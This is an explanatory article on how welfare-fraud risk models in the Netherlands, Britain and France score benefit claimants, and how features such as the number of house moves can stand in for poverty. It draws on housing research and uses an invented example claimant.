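# How anomaly detectors learn to treat poverty-linked behaviour as suspicious

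## How benefit agencies score people for fraud and error

Benefit agencies pay money to people who meet legal conditions, such as having a low income, a disability or a child at home. The agencies depend largely on claimants (the people who apply for or receive a benefit) to report changes in their circumstances, so some payments are too high. No agency has the staff to look closely at every file, so many use a risk model, a program that gives claimants a score, and investigate the people who score highest.

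These scores are based mostly on ordinary facts, such as earnings, savings, who lives in the household and sometimes how often the claimant has changed address. Several of these are also associated with hardship, meaning low or unstable income, debt or insecure housing. Most people on a means-tested benefit are in some hardship, so claimants differ mainly in how severe it is. A model meant to find wrong payments may therefore end up ranking claimants by how precarious their lives are.

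### From an address to an investigation

Ruth, an invented claimant, rents privately, receives help with her rent and has moved four times in three years. Each time, she told the agency, and a clerk typed the new address and a start date into her administrative record. The record now contains five addresses and four moving dates, but not why she moved.

A program then turns the record into a feature, which is one input to a model. Here the feature is the number of moves in the past three years, and Ruth's value is 4. Someone had to choose that feature, and the same dates could have yielded the number of days at her current address, which Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found among the inputs to a model in Rotterdam. The way staff type addresses can also affect the count. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that staff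 at a service centre of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match records for the same person. A careless program could count an address retyped in a different format as a move.

The model then calculates a score. Suppose it starts every claimant at −3.5, adds 0.4 for each move, and adds or subtracts something for each other feature. Ruth's other features are unremarkable and contribute nothing, so her four moves bring her total to −3.5 + (4 × 0.4) = −1.9. A standard formula, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.718, converts any total to a score between 0 and 1. Ruth's score is 0.13, compared with 0.03 if she had never moved.

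Read as a probability, Ruth's score of 0.13 means there is an 87 per cent chance that nothing is wrong with her claim. The agency ranks its 20,000 claimants by score and investigates the top 1,000, which is as many as its staff can handle. Most claimants score below 0.05, so Ruth ranks 640th and is investigated. Rotterdam used a ranked list of this kind between 2017 and 2021 and referred the top 10 per cent. Other agencies set a cut-off score in advance and refer every claim above it.

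An investigator now opens Ruth's file. Investigations vary considerably. In Amsterdam, officials can request bank records, summon people to city hall and in some cases visit a home unannounced, and payments may stall in the meantime, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Ruth has to find tenancy papers from landlords she no longer speaks to. The investigation could end in a correction, a demand for repayment or the loss of her benefit. The investigator finds nothing wrong, records that result and closes the file. An agency can use the outcomes of old investigations to train its next model, so Ruth's result may become training data.

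### Rules, outliers and past cases

Ruth's agency could have selected her file in other ways. The simplest is a fixed rule written by an official, such as reviewing any claim with three or more moves in three years, or any claim where declared earnings differ from the tax office's figure. In *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, calls rule-based systems deterministic because the same inputs always give the same result, and contrasts them with probabilistic models. The contrast is a little misleading for risk scoring, because a trained model whose weights no longer change will also give Ruth 0.13 every time. It is more useful to ask where the rule came from, because an official chose the fixed rule and can try to defend it.

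An anomaly detector, in the strict sense, scores how unusual a record is, and it needs no examples of proven wrongdoing. If most claimants have moved at most once in three years, a claimant who has moved four times gets a higher score, even without evidence that frequent movers are overpaid.

Supervised models need examples. The designers choose an outcome to predict, called the target, such as an overpayment above £500. Each past case carries a label recording whether that outcome occurred. A training program adjusts the weights until cases with the outcome tend to score higher than cases without it. In Ruth's agency, this process produced the weight of 0.4 per move, and quite possibly no official ever looked at that number.

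Newspapers tend to call all of these systems "fraud detection" or "anomaly detection", and agencies use the terms almost as loosely. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), from France's family benefit offices (Caf), uses *anomalie* for an inconsistency that triggers a check, such as a mismatch with another agency's data. Most of the welfare systems that outsiders have documented are supervised or rule-based, and strict anomaly detectors seldom appear in the public record.

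Official information on how widely agencies use these methods is patchy. The OECD (2025) named fraud detection as one of three common uses of AI in social programmes, alongside client support and back-office work, and expected it to spread quickly. Its earlier *Modernising access to social protection* found that only a few countries reported using AI for this purpose, and that other kinds of automated decision-making were more common. In Britain, the National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model in live use and four more in development, alongside a larger set of data-matching rules and rule-based reviews. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the live model was still running in April 2026. Denmark has around 100 such models for tackling fraud, according to the National Audit Office, which got the figure from DWP rather than from Denmark.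 In the Netherlands, where a government had already resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, Rotterdam and Amsterdam have both stopped using their models.

The French offices put a new model into service in January 2026. In 2024 they made 31.5 million checks, of which 92 per cent were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with other bodies. The risk model then in use accounted for 166,000 checks, under 1 per cent of the total, but for 46 per cent of in-person inspections by officers. A model can therefore strongly influence who receives the most intrusive checks even when it accounts for few checks overall.

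### Fraud, honest mistakes and the office's own errors

Suppose the investigator had found that Ruth's rent fell when she last moved but her benefit did not. If she hid the lower rent, that is fraud. If she believed her new landlord would report it, that is claimant error. If she reported it herself and the agency left her letter unprocessed for two months, the agency is at fault, and British statisticians call this official error. The overpayment, meaning benefit paid above entitlement, is the same in each case.

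The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) shows that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated its 2025-26 losses at £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimant error and £1.1 billion from official error. Under the definitions in DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), a case counts as fraud if the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on their entitlement and there is evidence *or suspicion* of fraudulent intent. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* warns that the estimates do not measure proven fraud.

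The other category boundaries are no clearer. DWP sometimes records a claimant error when a person has misdeclared income from another benefit, even though DWP pays that benefit and has the amount on file. The National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018-19 and thinks such cases belong under official error. A larger example is Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, where DWP estimated overpayments at £660 million. That estimate left out a further £1,030 million, well over half of the combined total, that went to people whose needs had lessened and who could not reasonably have known to report it.

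Most risk models predict overpayment rather than intent, partly because overpayment is easier to establish. An agency can work it out by subtracting what the rules allow from what it paid. Fraud requires a finding about what somebody knew and meant, which databases don't record. Such findings are also scarce, which leaves little data to train on. In France, 7 per cent of the model-led checks in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. The Caf says that all its checks look for errors in what people declared, except in cases selected by a specialist national fraud unit. Rotterdam labelled its training data "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but Lighthouse Reports found that the label covered both deliberate and unintended breaches.

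DWP's one live model is an exception. It deals with advances, early payments to people waiting for their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, it estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and its training labels come from the outcomes of past requests. A caseworker decides each flagged request without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent it. So even this model's definition of fraud rests on decisions by office staff, not court verdicts. The model's scale is also modest. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, and it told Parliament that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

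### What a flag is worth

A system that checks claims can flag a wrong claim, flag a correct one, pass a wrong one or pass a correct one. A confusion matrix is a grid that shows how many claims fall into each of these four groups. The one below assumes 1,000 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and a test that flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
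|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 24 (true positives) | 97 (false positives) | 121 |
| **Not flagged** | 6 (false negatives) | 873 (true negatives) | 879 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, which data scientists call precision, is the share of flags that are correct, 24 out of 121, or about one in five. Some writers instead use "hit rate" for the share of wrong claims that the test catches, here 24 out of 30. The false positive rate is the share of *correct claims* that the test flags, 97 out of 970, or 10 per cent. The false positive share is the share of *flags* that are mistaken, 97 out of 121, or 80 per cent.

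Suppose 970 of 1,000 claims are honest, and a test wrongly flags 97 of them and correctly flags 24 of the other 30. An agency could say that the test flags only one honest claimant in ten, and a critic could reply that four flags in five are mistaken. Both would be describing the same 97 people. Overall accuracy doesn't help settle the disagreement, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 970 claims, compared with 897 for the test.

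The hit rate is so poor because wrong claims are rare, and 10 per cent of a large group easily outnumbers 80 per cent of a small one. If *p* is the base rate (the share of all claims that are wrong), *c* the share of wrong claims caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

hit rate = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Real base rates vary widely between benefits. DWP found an overpayment in 2 of every 100 State Pension claims, 3 for Personal Independence Payment, 21 for Universal Credit and 33 for Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. The same test would be right about one flag in seven on the State Pension, two in three on Universal Credit and four in five on Pension Credit. These base rates include quite small overpayments, so a model that looks only for large ones has a lower base rate and, other things equal, a smaller share of its flags will be right.

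Agencies often promote these systems by comparing them with random selection. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. If that means the model triples the hit rate, the rate would be 9 in 100 where the base rate is 3 in 100, and 63 in 100 where it is 21 in 100. Without the base rate, readers can tell very little from "three times" about how many people an agency wrongly flags. An agency can learn the base rate only by checking some claims at random, as DWP does for its national estimates and the French offices do with 6,000 files a year.

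Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and advocates made this kind of argument in 2022, when the city was building a risk model called Smart Check. The council wrote that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it also applies to the city's ordinary procedure, which relied on caseworkers to pick out suspicious applications. A city adviser told the Pulitzer Center that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

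### Wrongdoing or hardship

A false positive rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 50 of the 970 people with correct claims are frequent movers like Ruth, and that the test flags 30 of them. Their false positive rate is 60 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for the other 920 people. The table would not show this difference because it counts all 970 people together.

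A model can learn to treat poverty-linked behaviour as suspicious through a proxy, a feature that carries information the model was not given or was not meant to use. For example, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity where people of one background live close together. The Pulitzer Center found that Amsterdam tried to keep proxies of that kind out of Smart Check, yet the number of addresses on file was one of the model's 15 inputs. That number reflects at least two things about people who move often. Each move can bring a new rent or a new household to report, and so a new chance of an overpayment, but frequent moves can also be a sign of insecure housing. A count of addresses alone does not let the model separate the two.

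The count of moves could raise Ruth's score for the wrong reason even if the program has no bug. A bug makes the code do something its designers didn't intend, such as counting a retyped address as a move. A specification error is a mistake in the features, target, training cases or cut-off that the designers chose for the model. Ordinary software testing checks the code against its specification, so it can catch the retyped address but can miss an error in the specification itself.

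Ruth's 0.13 may reflect a real tendency for frequent movers to be overpaid, or it may reflect which people past investigators chose to look at. The number would be the same in either case. Real overpayments can also result from hardship rather than wrongdoing. A claimant who leaves a flat in a hurry, sleeps at her sister's and forgets to report the move for six weeks may well receive more than she is due. A model that flags her would then be correct about the overpayment, even though she did nothing dishonest.

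## Who moves house often, and why

Ruth's four moves in three years were enough to get her file sent to an investigator. Whether that many moves should look suspicious depends on who else moves that often and why. Sociologists have studied residential mobility, or how often people move, since the 1950s. Most of the detailed work is American, so it applies only roughly to Rotterdam or Copenhagen, where rental laws are different.

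### Tenants move and owners stay

Few people move in any one year. In the United States, 11.8 per cent of people moved in 2024, according to *Household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025), which uses Census Bureau data. Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies counted households instead and found that 11.2 per cent had moved, according to Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026).

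Renters move far more often than owners. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (2017) put the 2017 rate at 21.7 per cent for renters and 5.5 per cent for owners. This four-to-one ratio grows quickly when a program counts moves over several years. If each year were independent of the last, a renter would have about a 1 in 100 chance of moving three years running, and an owner about 1 in 6,000. The years are not independent, since some renters move constantly and others hardly ever, but the gap would still be large.

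*Housing history and future housing* (2025), from the housing ministry (MHCLG), reports that about 1.8 million households in England had moved in the previous 12 months. The ministry's *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025* gives the share of households in each tenure, which allows an estimate of the moving rate for each. Social renters are tenants of councils and housing associations.

| Tenure, England 2024-25 | Households (estimate) | Moved in during the past year | Share | Average time in current home |
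|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-occupiers | 16 million | 611,000 | 4% | 17.0 years |
| Social renters | 4.1 million | 189,000 | 5% | 12.2 years |
| Private renters | 4.7 million | 822,000 | 18% | 4.7 years |

These shares are slightly too low because the ministry's breakdown leaves out some moves between tenures. Even so, social renters move about as rarely as owners do, although as a group they are not well off. In the homelessness fact sheet from MHCLG's *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025*, 9 per cent of social renters reported being homeless in the past few years, compared with 4 per cent of private renters. Among claimants, the number of moves may therefore distinguish private tenants from council tenants better than it distinguishes the very poor from the less poor.

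Poorer people tend to move house more often. The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* compares American metropolitan areas on the share of people below the federal poverty line who moved within a year. In 2024, that share ranged from 16 or 17 per cent in the most settled areas to between 23 and 26 per cent in the least settled, all well above the national rate for people of all incomes. Coulton, Theodos and Turner (2012), in *Residential Mobility*, describe higher rates among low-income households, renters and younger families, three groups that overlap a good deal. *Completion of secondary education among children born in deprived neighbourhoods*, which covers Amsterdam and Stockholm, cites work linking frequent moves to disadvantage and family instability.

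Low income itself may not be what makes people move. *Predictors of Residential Mobility among Older Canadians* found no association between the level of household income and moving, but it did find one between a steep fall in income and moving. People who dropped by at least two fifths of the income scale had 1.85 times the odds of moving. Older Canadians are an unusual group to generalise from, but the result suggests that a high count of moves may pick out people whose lives have recently been disrupted, some of whom were not poor before.

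### Why poor tenants move

A landlord or an official imposes a forced move, for example by evicting the tenant, selling the house or condemning the building. A tenant makes a reactive move under pressure from events outside her control, such as her home becoming unfit to live in. She chooses a planned move in advance, usually for a better home or to be nearer work or family. Researchers draw the boundaries between these types differently, so their numbers vary widely.

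The best evidence on forced moves comes from the Milwaukee Area Renters Study, which surveyed 1,086 tenants in the city's private rented homes between 2009 and 2011, with a response rate of 83 per cent (Desmond and Shollenberger, 2015, *Forced Displacement From Rental Housing*). Interviewers visited tenants at home and used a two-year calendar to help them list every place they had stayed for at least a month, including shelters, jails and other people's houses. For each move, they asked a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about the reason, starting with eviction, then missed rent and condemned buildings, then rent rises and disrepair.

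The detailed questions were needed because some renters who are forced out don't consider themselves evicted. Rose and Tim, a couple Desmond met during fieldwork, had to leave their mobile home after Tim hurt his back at work. Their names appear in the civil court records, but Rose insisted they had not been evicted because no sheriff had thrown them out and changed the locks. The government's American Housing Survey uses an open question about why people moved, and in 2009 it classed between 2.1 and 5.5 per cent of renters' moves as forced. The Milwaukee questions produced a figure of 10.8 per cent over the same one-year span.

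Over two years, 13 per cent of Milwaukee tenants were forced to move at least once. Informal evictions, in which the landlord told the family to leave or changed the locks, made up 48 per cent of these forced moves. Formal evictions through the courts made up 24 per cent, foreclosure on the landlord 23 per cent and condemned buildings about 5 per cent. An agency that checked eviction-court records for innocent explanations of frequent moves would therefore miss about three-quarters of the forced ones.

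*Forced relocation and residential instability among urban renters* (Desmond, Gershenson and Kiviat, 2015) uses the same survey to explain why poorer tenants move more often than better-off ones. It concludes that poorer tenants lose their homes more often, and that one loss leads to further moves. A family that has to leave in a hurry often accepts a home in poor condition, and soon leaves that one too. The second move looks like a choice because nobody forces it, but it follows from the first, so a count of moves would record the same misfortune twice.

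The survey covers a single city at a time when foreclosures were unusually common. Without them, the figure falls from 13 per cent to 10. A survey of this kind also can't easily rule out that something else, such as illness, causes both the eviction and the moves that follow.

Illness can cause people to move. Dragan (2026), in *The impact of health shocks on housing instability*, used the address records of New Yorkers enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The study compared people who had a sudden hospital stay, after two years without one, with similar people who had none. The hospital stay added between 10 and 19 moves per 1,000 people per quarter to a base of about 50, and people kept moving more than expected for at least two years. Medical bills are an unlikely explanation, because Medicaid in New York charges patients almost nothing. The effect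 was about as large when the patient was a child, which makes it less likely that a divorce or a lost job caused both the hospital stay and the move. The effect was smaller for people in subsidised housing.

Interviews with poor families suggest that they choose even fewer of their moves than the Milwaukee figures imply. In *Why Poor Families Move (And Where They Go)*, DeLuca, Wood and Rosenblatt (2019) set out to explain why low-income Black families in American cities move often, but mostly from one disadvantaged neighbourhood to another. Other America's *Why Poor People Move and Where They Go*, an abstract of an earlier version, describes in-depth interviews with 100 low-income Black heads of families in Mobile, Alabama, and Baltimore. In about 70 per cent of their most recent moves, something made them leave at once, often against their will.

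HUD User's *Reflections on Recent Fieldwork in Mobile, Alabama, and Baltimore, Maryland*, from the US housing department, reports that the most common cause of moves was "unit failure". Either the tenant lost patience with the landlord's neglect or the home failed the inspection that comes with a rent subsidy. After a failed inspection, the family has to find another home before its subsidy voucher expires, and one family viewed 20 houses before finding one that passed. In these cases a public benefit programme triggered the move, but an agency that counted moves would hold it against the tenant.

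DeLuca and Christine Jang-Trettien later reviewed eight studies covering nearly 1,200 households in five cities, and again found that poor families made far more unplanned moves than planned ones. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, which helped pay for the research, reports this finding in *Factors Influencing Housing Decisions Among Low-Income Families* (2020).

These results seem to conflict with those from Milwaukee, where only 14 per cent of recent movers had been made to leave their last home. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Desmond and Shollenberger separately classify moves prompted by disrepair, rent rises, neighbourhood violence and break-ups as "responsive", and DeLuca would call many of these reactive. The samples also differ, as the Milwaukee survey covered private tenants at every income, whereas DeLuca's families were all poor and many used housing assistance.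 *Housing Report* (2019), by the New York anti-poverty charity Robin Hood, gives figures closer to Milwaukee's: 22 per cent of movers with rent protection had to leave, as did 15 per cent of those without it.

The wider definition seems better for deciding whether a move is evidence of dishonesty. A mother who leaves because the landlord won't fix the heating hasn't planned her move any more than one whose landlord has changed the locks.

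### Sofas, hostels and separations

Some moves don't involve a tenancy. Around 600,000 households in England reported in the MHCLG survey that they had been homeless in the past few years. *Mobility Decisions of Very Low-Income Households* describes how Americans who can't afford a place of their own often move in with relatives, friends or partners. American researchers call this doubling up, and the British call its more makeshift forms sofa-surfing.

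Homeless families tend to move often. *Looking back on childhood experiences of homelessness* draws on interviews with 22 young adults whose families had once been homeless. They had stayed in at least 6.4 places each, on average, and some could not recall how many. Three of the families had spent time in hotels, and one had slept in a car and on the floor of a shop. Someone with that history could leave addresses off a claim form because they had forgotten them, without meaning to hide anything.

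Separation is another common reason for moving. *Predictors of Residential Mobility among Older Canadians* found that people who had separated or lost a spouse had about two and a half times the odds of moving. A separation also changes the household, so a person who moves because of one can also be overpaid benefits through an honest mistake.

People who flee domestic violence may live at several addresses within a few months. A woman might move three times because of one event, first to a refuge, then to a hostel and then to a tenancy. She may also have good reason to keep her new address out of as many files as possible. The Milwaukee researchers classed such moves as responsive, so their 13 per cent figure excludes them.

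### Comfortable movers and people who can't leave

Many frequent movers are doing well financially. A student may change rooms every September, and a graduate may move cities twice for work and then buy a flat. Millennials moved more than any other American generation in most years between 2005 and 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Birth Cohorts Geographic Mobility Report* (2025). In England, 191,000 households moved from private renting into ownership in a single year. MHCLG figures on first-time buyers are a rough guide to the age and income of these households. First-time buyers were 34 on average, and about 64 per cent were in the top two fifths by income, compared with 4 per cent in the bottom fifth.

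Not all young people who move often are well off. *The role of residential mobility in reproducing socioeconomic stratification* singles out young adults who move in rapid succession, but does not settle whether the moves cause their troubles at school and work or result from them. Few well-off movers claim means-tested benefits, so they weaken the link between moving and hardship much less among a benefit agency's claimants than in the whole population.

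A more serious objection is that many poor people hardly move at all. For *I Can't Afford to Move*, Schmidt (2024) interviewed 131 tenants with children in Los Angeles, about half of them on very low incomes. The poorer tenants had lived in their homes for about five years, compared with a national average of about two for renters. Middle-income tenants had stayed nearly as long, so the length of stay proves little by itself, but the two groups differed in whether they could leave. Many of the poorer tenants put up with serious disrepair because they saw nowhere else to go, while better-off tenants whose landlords ignored repairs made plans to move out. Schmidt argues that urban sociology has a "mobility bias" because it has studied people who move and neglected people who are stuck.

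Schmidt's argument also bears on the long decline in moving. The American rate was 15.4 per cent in 2010, well above the latest figures, and among renters it fell from 35.2 per cent in 1988 to 21.7 per cent in 2017. The decline may have paused. CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since 2019* reports that household moves rose 12.1 per cent, to 12.3 million, in the Census Bureau's 2025 survey. English private tenants are staying longer too, 4.7 years on average compared with 3.7 in 2010-11. *New figures challenge assumptions about insecure PRS tenants*, from the landlord news site LandlordZONE, presents this as evidence that renting is less insecure than the government maintains. That may be partly right, but tenants also stay longer when they can't afford a deposit on another flat, and the average doesn't show how many stay for that reason.

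A risk model that adds points for moves gives none to a family that hasn't moved because it is trapped in a damp flat, so counting moves misses that family's hardship. As moving becomes rarer, the remaining frequent movers look more unusual.

### How an address register miscounts

Researchers can ask people where they have lived, but an agency usually relies on a register of addresses and dates that people report and clerks enter. The number of moves in the register can be too high or too low even if the clerks make no mistakes.

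Late registration is the simplest problem. Suppose a man moves in January and again in April, and reports nothing until May. The register will show one move if the clerk enters only his current address, but two if the clerk asks about the months in between and enters both moves. Some programs also use the date of entry instead of the date of the move, which can make them count an old move as falling within the three-year window.

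Postal addresses can also misrepresent how often people move. A person without a settled home may have letters sent to a friend or a charity, so the register shows one stable address while he sleeps in six places. The register may record a false move when a woman stays put but redirects her post to her mother's house.

Moves into shared homes are even harder to record. A man who sleeps on his brother's sofa may never register there, perhaps because the brother's lease forbids lodgers or because another adult in the home would reduce the brother's own benefit. The register still lists him at his old address, along with whoever lives there now. Registers seldom record stays in hotel rooms, in cars or on shop floors. Even the Milwaukee interviewers, who were looking for such places, left out stays of less than a month.

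Addresses also tend to get updated when people deal with an office, so a rise in recorded moves can reflect more paperwork rather than more moving. Dragan checked for this because patients give hospitals their address. If paperwork explained the result, planned admissions such as joint replacements should also have led to extra recorded moves, but they produced no meaningful increase. The main result also held when Dragan used doctors' diagnostic codes for housing problems instead of addresses. Agencies that use moves as a feature could run comparable checks.

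The worst distortion for a fraud model is that the count of moves partly measures how conscientiously people report them, so honest reporting raises the risk score. Ruth reported all four of her moves and scored 0.13 under the invented model. A tenant who moved just as often but reported only one move would score 0.04 and probably escape investigation, even though an unreported move is the kind that leaves a benefit at the wrong level.

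### What four moves reveal about one person

Suppose an official knows only that Ruth rents privately and has moved four times. The Milwaukee survey found a 14 per cent chance that a recent mover's move was forced. If the same chance applied to each of Ruth's moves, the chance that at least one was forced would be 1 − 0.86⁴, or 45 per cent. If we instead used DeLuca's figure of 70 per cent for reactive moves among poor families, the chance that at least one was reactive would be 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99 per cent.

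Both calculations assume that the moves are independent, but they are not. Forced moves tend to happen repeatedly to the same people, which lowers the chance that a given person has had one. But people who have moved four times are disproportionately those for whom one forced move led to others, which raises the chance. The official can reasonably suspect that something went wrong in Ruth's housing, but cannot tell from the number of moves whether 45 or 99 per cent is the better estimate. Neither figure is evidence of whether she declared her rent correctly.

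Researchers need more than addresses to separate troubled moves from ordinary ones. *Difficult Life Events, Selective Migration and Spatial Inequalities in Mental Health* used a British household panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, to identify moves that coincided with a relationship breakdown, an eviction or repossession, or a lost job. This was possible because the panel recorded changes of partner and employment, and because interviewers had asked people why they moved. A benefit agency often already has records of changes of partner and employment, but it would have to ask Ruth why she moved.

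## Moves and addresses as inputs to real risk models

Ruth and her agency are invented, but real agencies have scored people on how often they moved. The best record comes from the Netherlands, where Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the tax authority, used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which rent and childcare benefit claims its staff would check by hand. The model scored new claims and changes to existing ones before each monthly payment. Toeslagen then withheld payment on the highest-scoring claims until someone had dealt with them.

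### The Dutch indicator table

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, disclosed details of the model in a letter to parliament in April 2022. One annex, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, explains how officials studied the model's selections. Another is a table of features, called indicators in Dutch, that gives the average of each for all claimants and for those the model selected.

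| Benefit | Indicator | All claimants | Selected claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare | Moves in the population register | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Childcare | Claimant's yearly income | €38,485 | €14,948 |
| Childcare | Receives social assistance | 2% | 19% |
| Childcare | Behind on health insurance premiums | 1% | 23% |
| Childcare | Has a partner | 86% | 23% |
| Rent | Moves declared by the claimant | 0.8 | 2.8 |
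| Rent | Moves in the population register | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rent | Claimant's yearly income | €16,030 | €8,994 |
| Rent | Behind on health insurance premiums | 3% | 13% |

The gap in moves also appears in the medians, so a few extreme cases don't explain it. The median claimant for rent benefit had declared no moves, while the median selected claimant had declared two. For childcare benefit, the medians were zero and one.

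In a fuller version of the table, the officials who compiled it added a column of possible reasons for including these indicators in the model, but warned that they did not know the original justification. For childcare benefit, they suggested that moving house might disrupt a family's childcare. For rent benefit, they wrote only that complicated situations can lead to mistakes. They acknowledged that unpaid health premiums point to money trouble and not directly to a wrong claim, but wondered, without offering evidence, whether people in arrears are more tempted to "borrow" from Toeslagen by filing a false claim.

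Some of the other indicators are much easier to defend. One recorded whether the declared rent was divisible by ten, which was true of 42 per cent of selected claims and 6 per cent of all claims. Dutch rents usually run to the cent, so a round number suggests that the claimant guessed instead of copying the figure from the lease. The number of moves is a fact about the claimant's life, and connecting it to a mistake on the form requires a further argument.

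### Reading the averages

The table's column headings give 2,604,999 "persons" for childcare benefit and 6,781,558 for rent benefit, but these totals almost certainly count people more than once. The analysts took one run of the model from the middle of each year from 2015 to 2019 and appear to have added the five together, so a family that claimed throughout would count five times. Dividing by five gives about 521,000 claimants per run for childcare benefit and 1.36 million for rent benefit, which is far more plausible.

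Some people were also selected more than once. According to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, staff handled about 92,000 selected claims from about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019. The repetition probably has little effect on the averages, but it would be wrong to say that the model scored nine million people.

The gap in moves doesn't show how heavily the model weighed them, because a model that ignores moves could produce a similar gap. For example, if a fifth of claimants have low incomes and have moved twice on average, while everyone else has moved 0.5 times on average, the average for all claimants is 0.8. A model that uses only income, and selects only people with low incomes, would then select a group that averages 2 moves without having any address data. The real averages for childcare benefit were 0.8 for all claimants and 1.9 for those selected.

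The Dutch model used moves in only some of its runs. Registered moves counted towards the childcare score in 26 runs, while the hours of care claimed counted in 92, so registered moves did not count in at least 66 runs. The averages still cover everyone selected from 2015 to 2019, presumably including the people the model selected in those runs. For rent benefit, declared moves counted in 47 runs and registered moves in only 10.

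Officials concluded that nobody could work out the effect of a single indicator on the score, because the weights shifted as the model received new examples of correct and incorrect claims, and the indicators could strengthen or weaken one another. An indicator's effect therefore can't be given as one number for the whole period. But if Toeslagen had kept the model and data from a particular month, it could change the number of moves in each claim and score the claims again to see how the scores differed.

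Without such a test, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën concluded from the averages that a selected claimant who had scored differently on one indicator would probably still have landed in the highest-risk group, because selected claimants differed from the rest on many indicators. That may be true of people near the top of the list, but it is much less certain for those who only just made the list and might have stayed off it with one fewer move. Group averages don't show how many people were in that position.

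The counts of moves are puzzling. Registered moves averaged 0.8 among claimants for childcare benefit but only 0.1 among claimants for rent benefit, although tenants generally move more than owners. The two counts may cover different periods, which the table does not give, or the program may have recorded missing data as zero. Its compilers noticed that selected claimants for rent benefit had declared far more moves than the register confirmed, but so had claimants in general. Declared moves were seven times registered moves in the selected group and eight times in the whole population.

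The model had no indicator for where people lived, but residents of the largest cities were overrepresented among its highest scores. In November 2019, officials looked at the 1,000 claimants with the highest childcare scores from one month. Of these, 30.8 per cent lived in the four largest cities, compared with 12.5 per cent of the others. The difference in income was much larger, with 82.3 per cent having a household income below €20,000, compared with 7.3 per cent of the others.

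Officials attributed part of this pattern to the benefit rules, under which low-income families receive the largest payments and can therefore face the largest repayments. Any model that looks for large overpayments will lean towards poorer claimants to some extent. A very low declared income may also be an error. Childcare benefit is mainly for parents who work, yet 16 per cent of selected claimants had declared an income of zero, compared with 1 per cent of all claimants. Neither point explains why the model also used unpaid health premiums.

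### The childcare benefits scandal

Over six years, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The demands for repayment put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Much of the damage came from what happened after a claim was selected. Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could leave a family with a very large debt. Staff could stop the family's childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing, or because the parents had not paid a small part of their own share of the cost.

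That strictness also makes the model's results hard to judge. In a later official count of 92,765 handled claims for the two benefits, staff stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of cases, lowered it in 27 per cent, left it unchanged in 27 per cent and raised it in 6 per cent. About two-thirds of the claims the model picked therefore led to a cut, but the stopped benefits are weak evidence that those claims were wrong, because a missing document was enough to stop a benefit.

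It is unclear how much the model contributed to the scandal, as Lighthouse Reports also says. The model selected about 20,000 people for checks on their childcare benefit between 2014 and 2019, but not all of them were wronged, since some kept their benefit. Officials also selected other parents without the model, for instance by investigating everyone who used a suspected childminding agency.

In December 2021, the government told parliament that the special fraud investigations known as CAF did not use the model. It corrected this four months later. A screening team that helped to set up such investigations had received the model's scores, and Toeslagen had also used them to pick addresses for visits by joint inspection teams. The accountancy firm PwC then investigated how widely the scores had been shared (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023).

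Another indicator was whether a claimant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister.

The government promised each recognised victim of the scandal at least €30,000, but deciding who qualifies and what further losses to repay has taken years. In 2022 the ministry was still examining the separate question of whether selection by the model should entitle anyone to compensation.

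### Rotterdam's days and Amsterdam's addresses

Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, and more than a dozen of them concerned where and how a person lived. They included the city district, the people sharing the home and the number of days at the current address. The number of days shows how recently a person moved, but not how often. Suppose a widow leaves her home of thirty years on the same day as a man who has been moving every few months. A count of moves would distinguish them, but their number of days will be the same until one of them moves again.

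Ruth's invented model adds 0.4 for each move, regardless of her other details. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of the number of days at an address is hard to describe. The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a claimant's record. A tree might test whether someone had lived at an address for fewer than 200 days, and then test their age only if they had. Two people with 199 and 201 days could therefore go down different branches, and a third person's score might not depend on the number of days at all.

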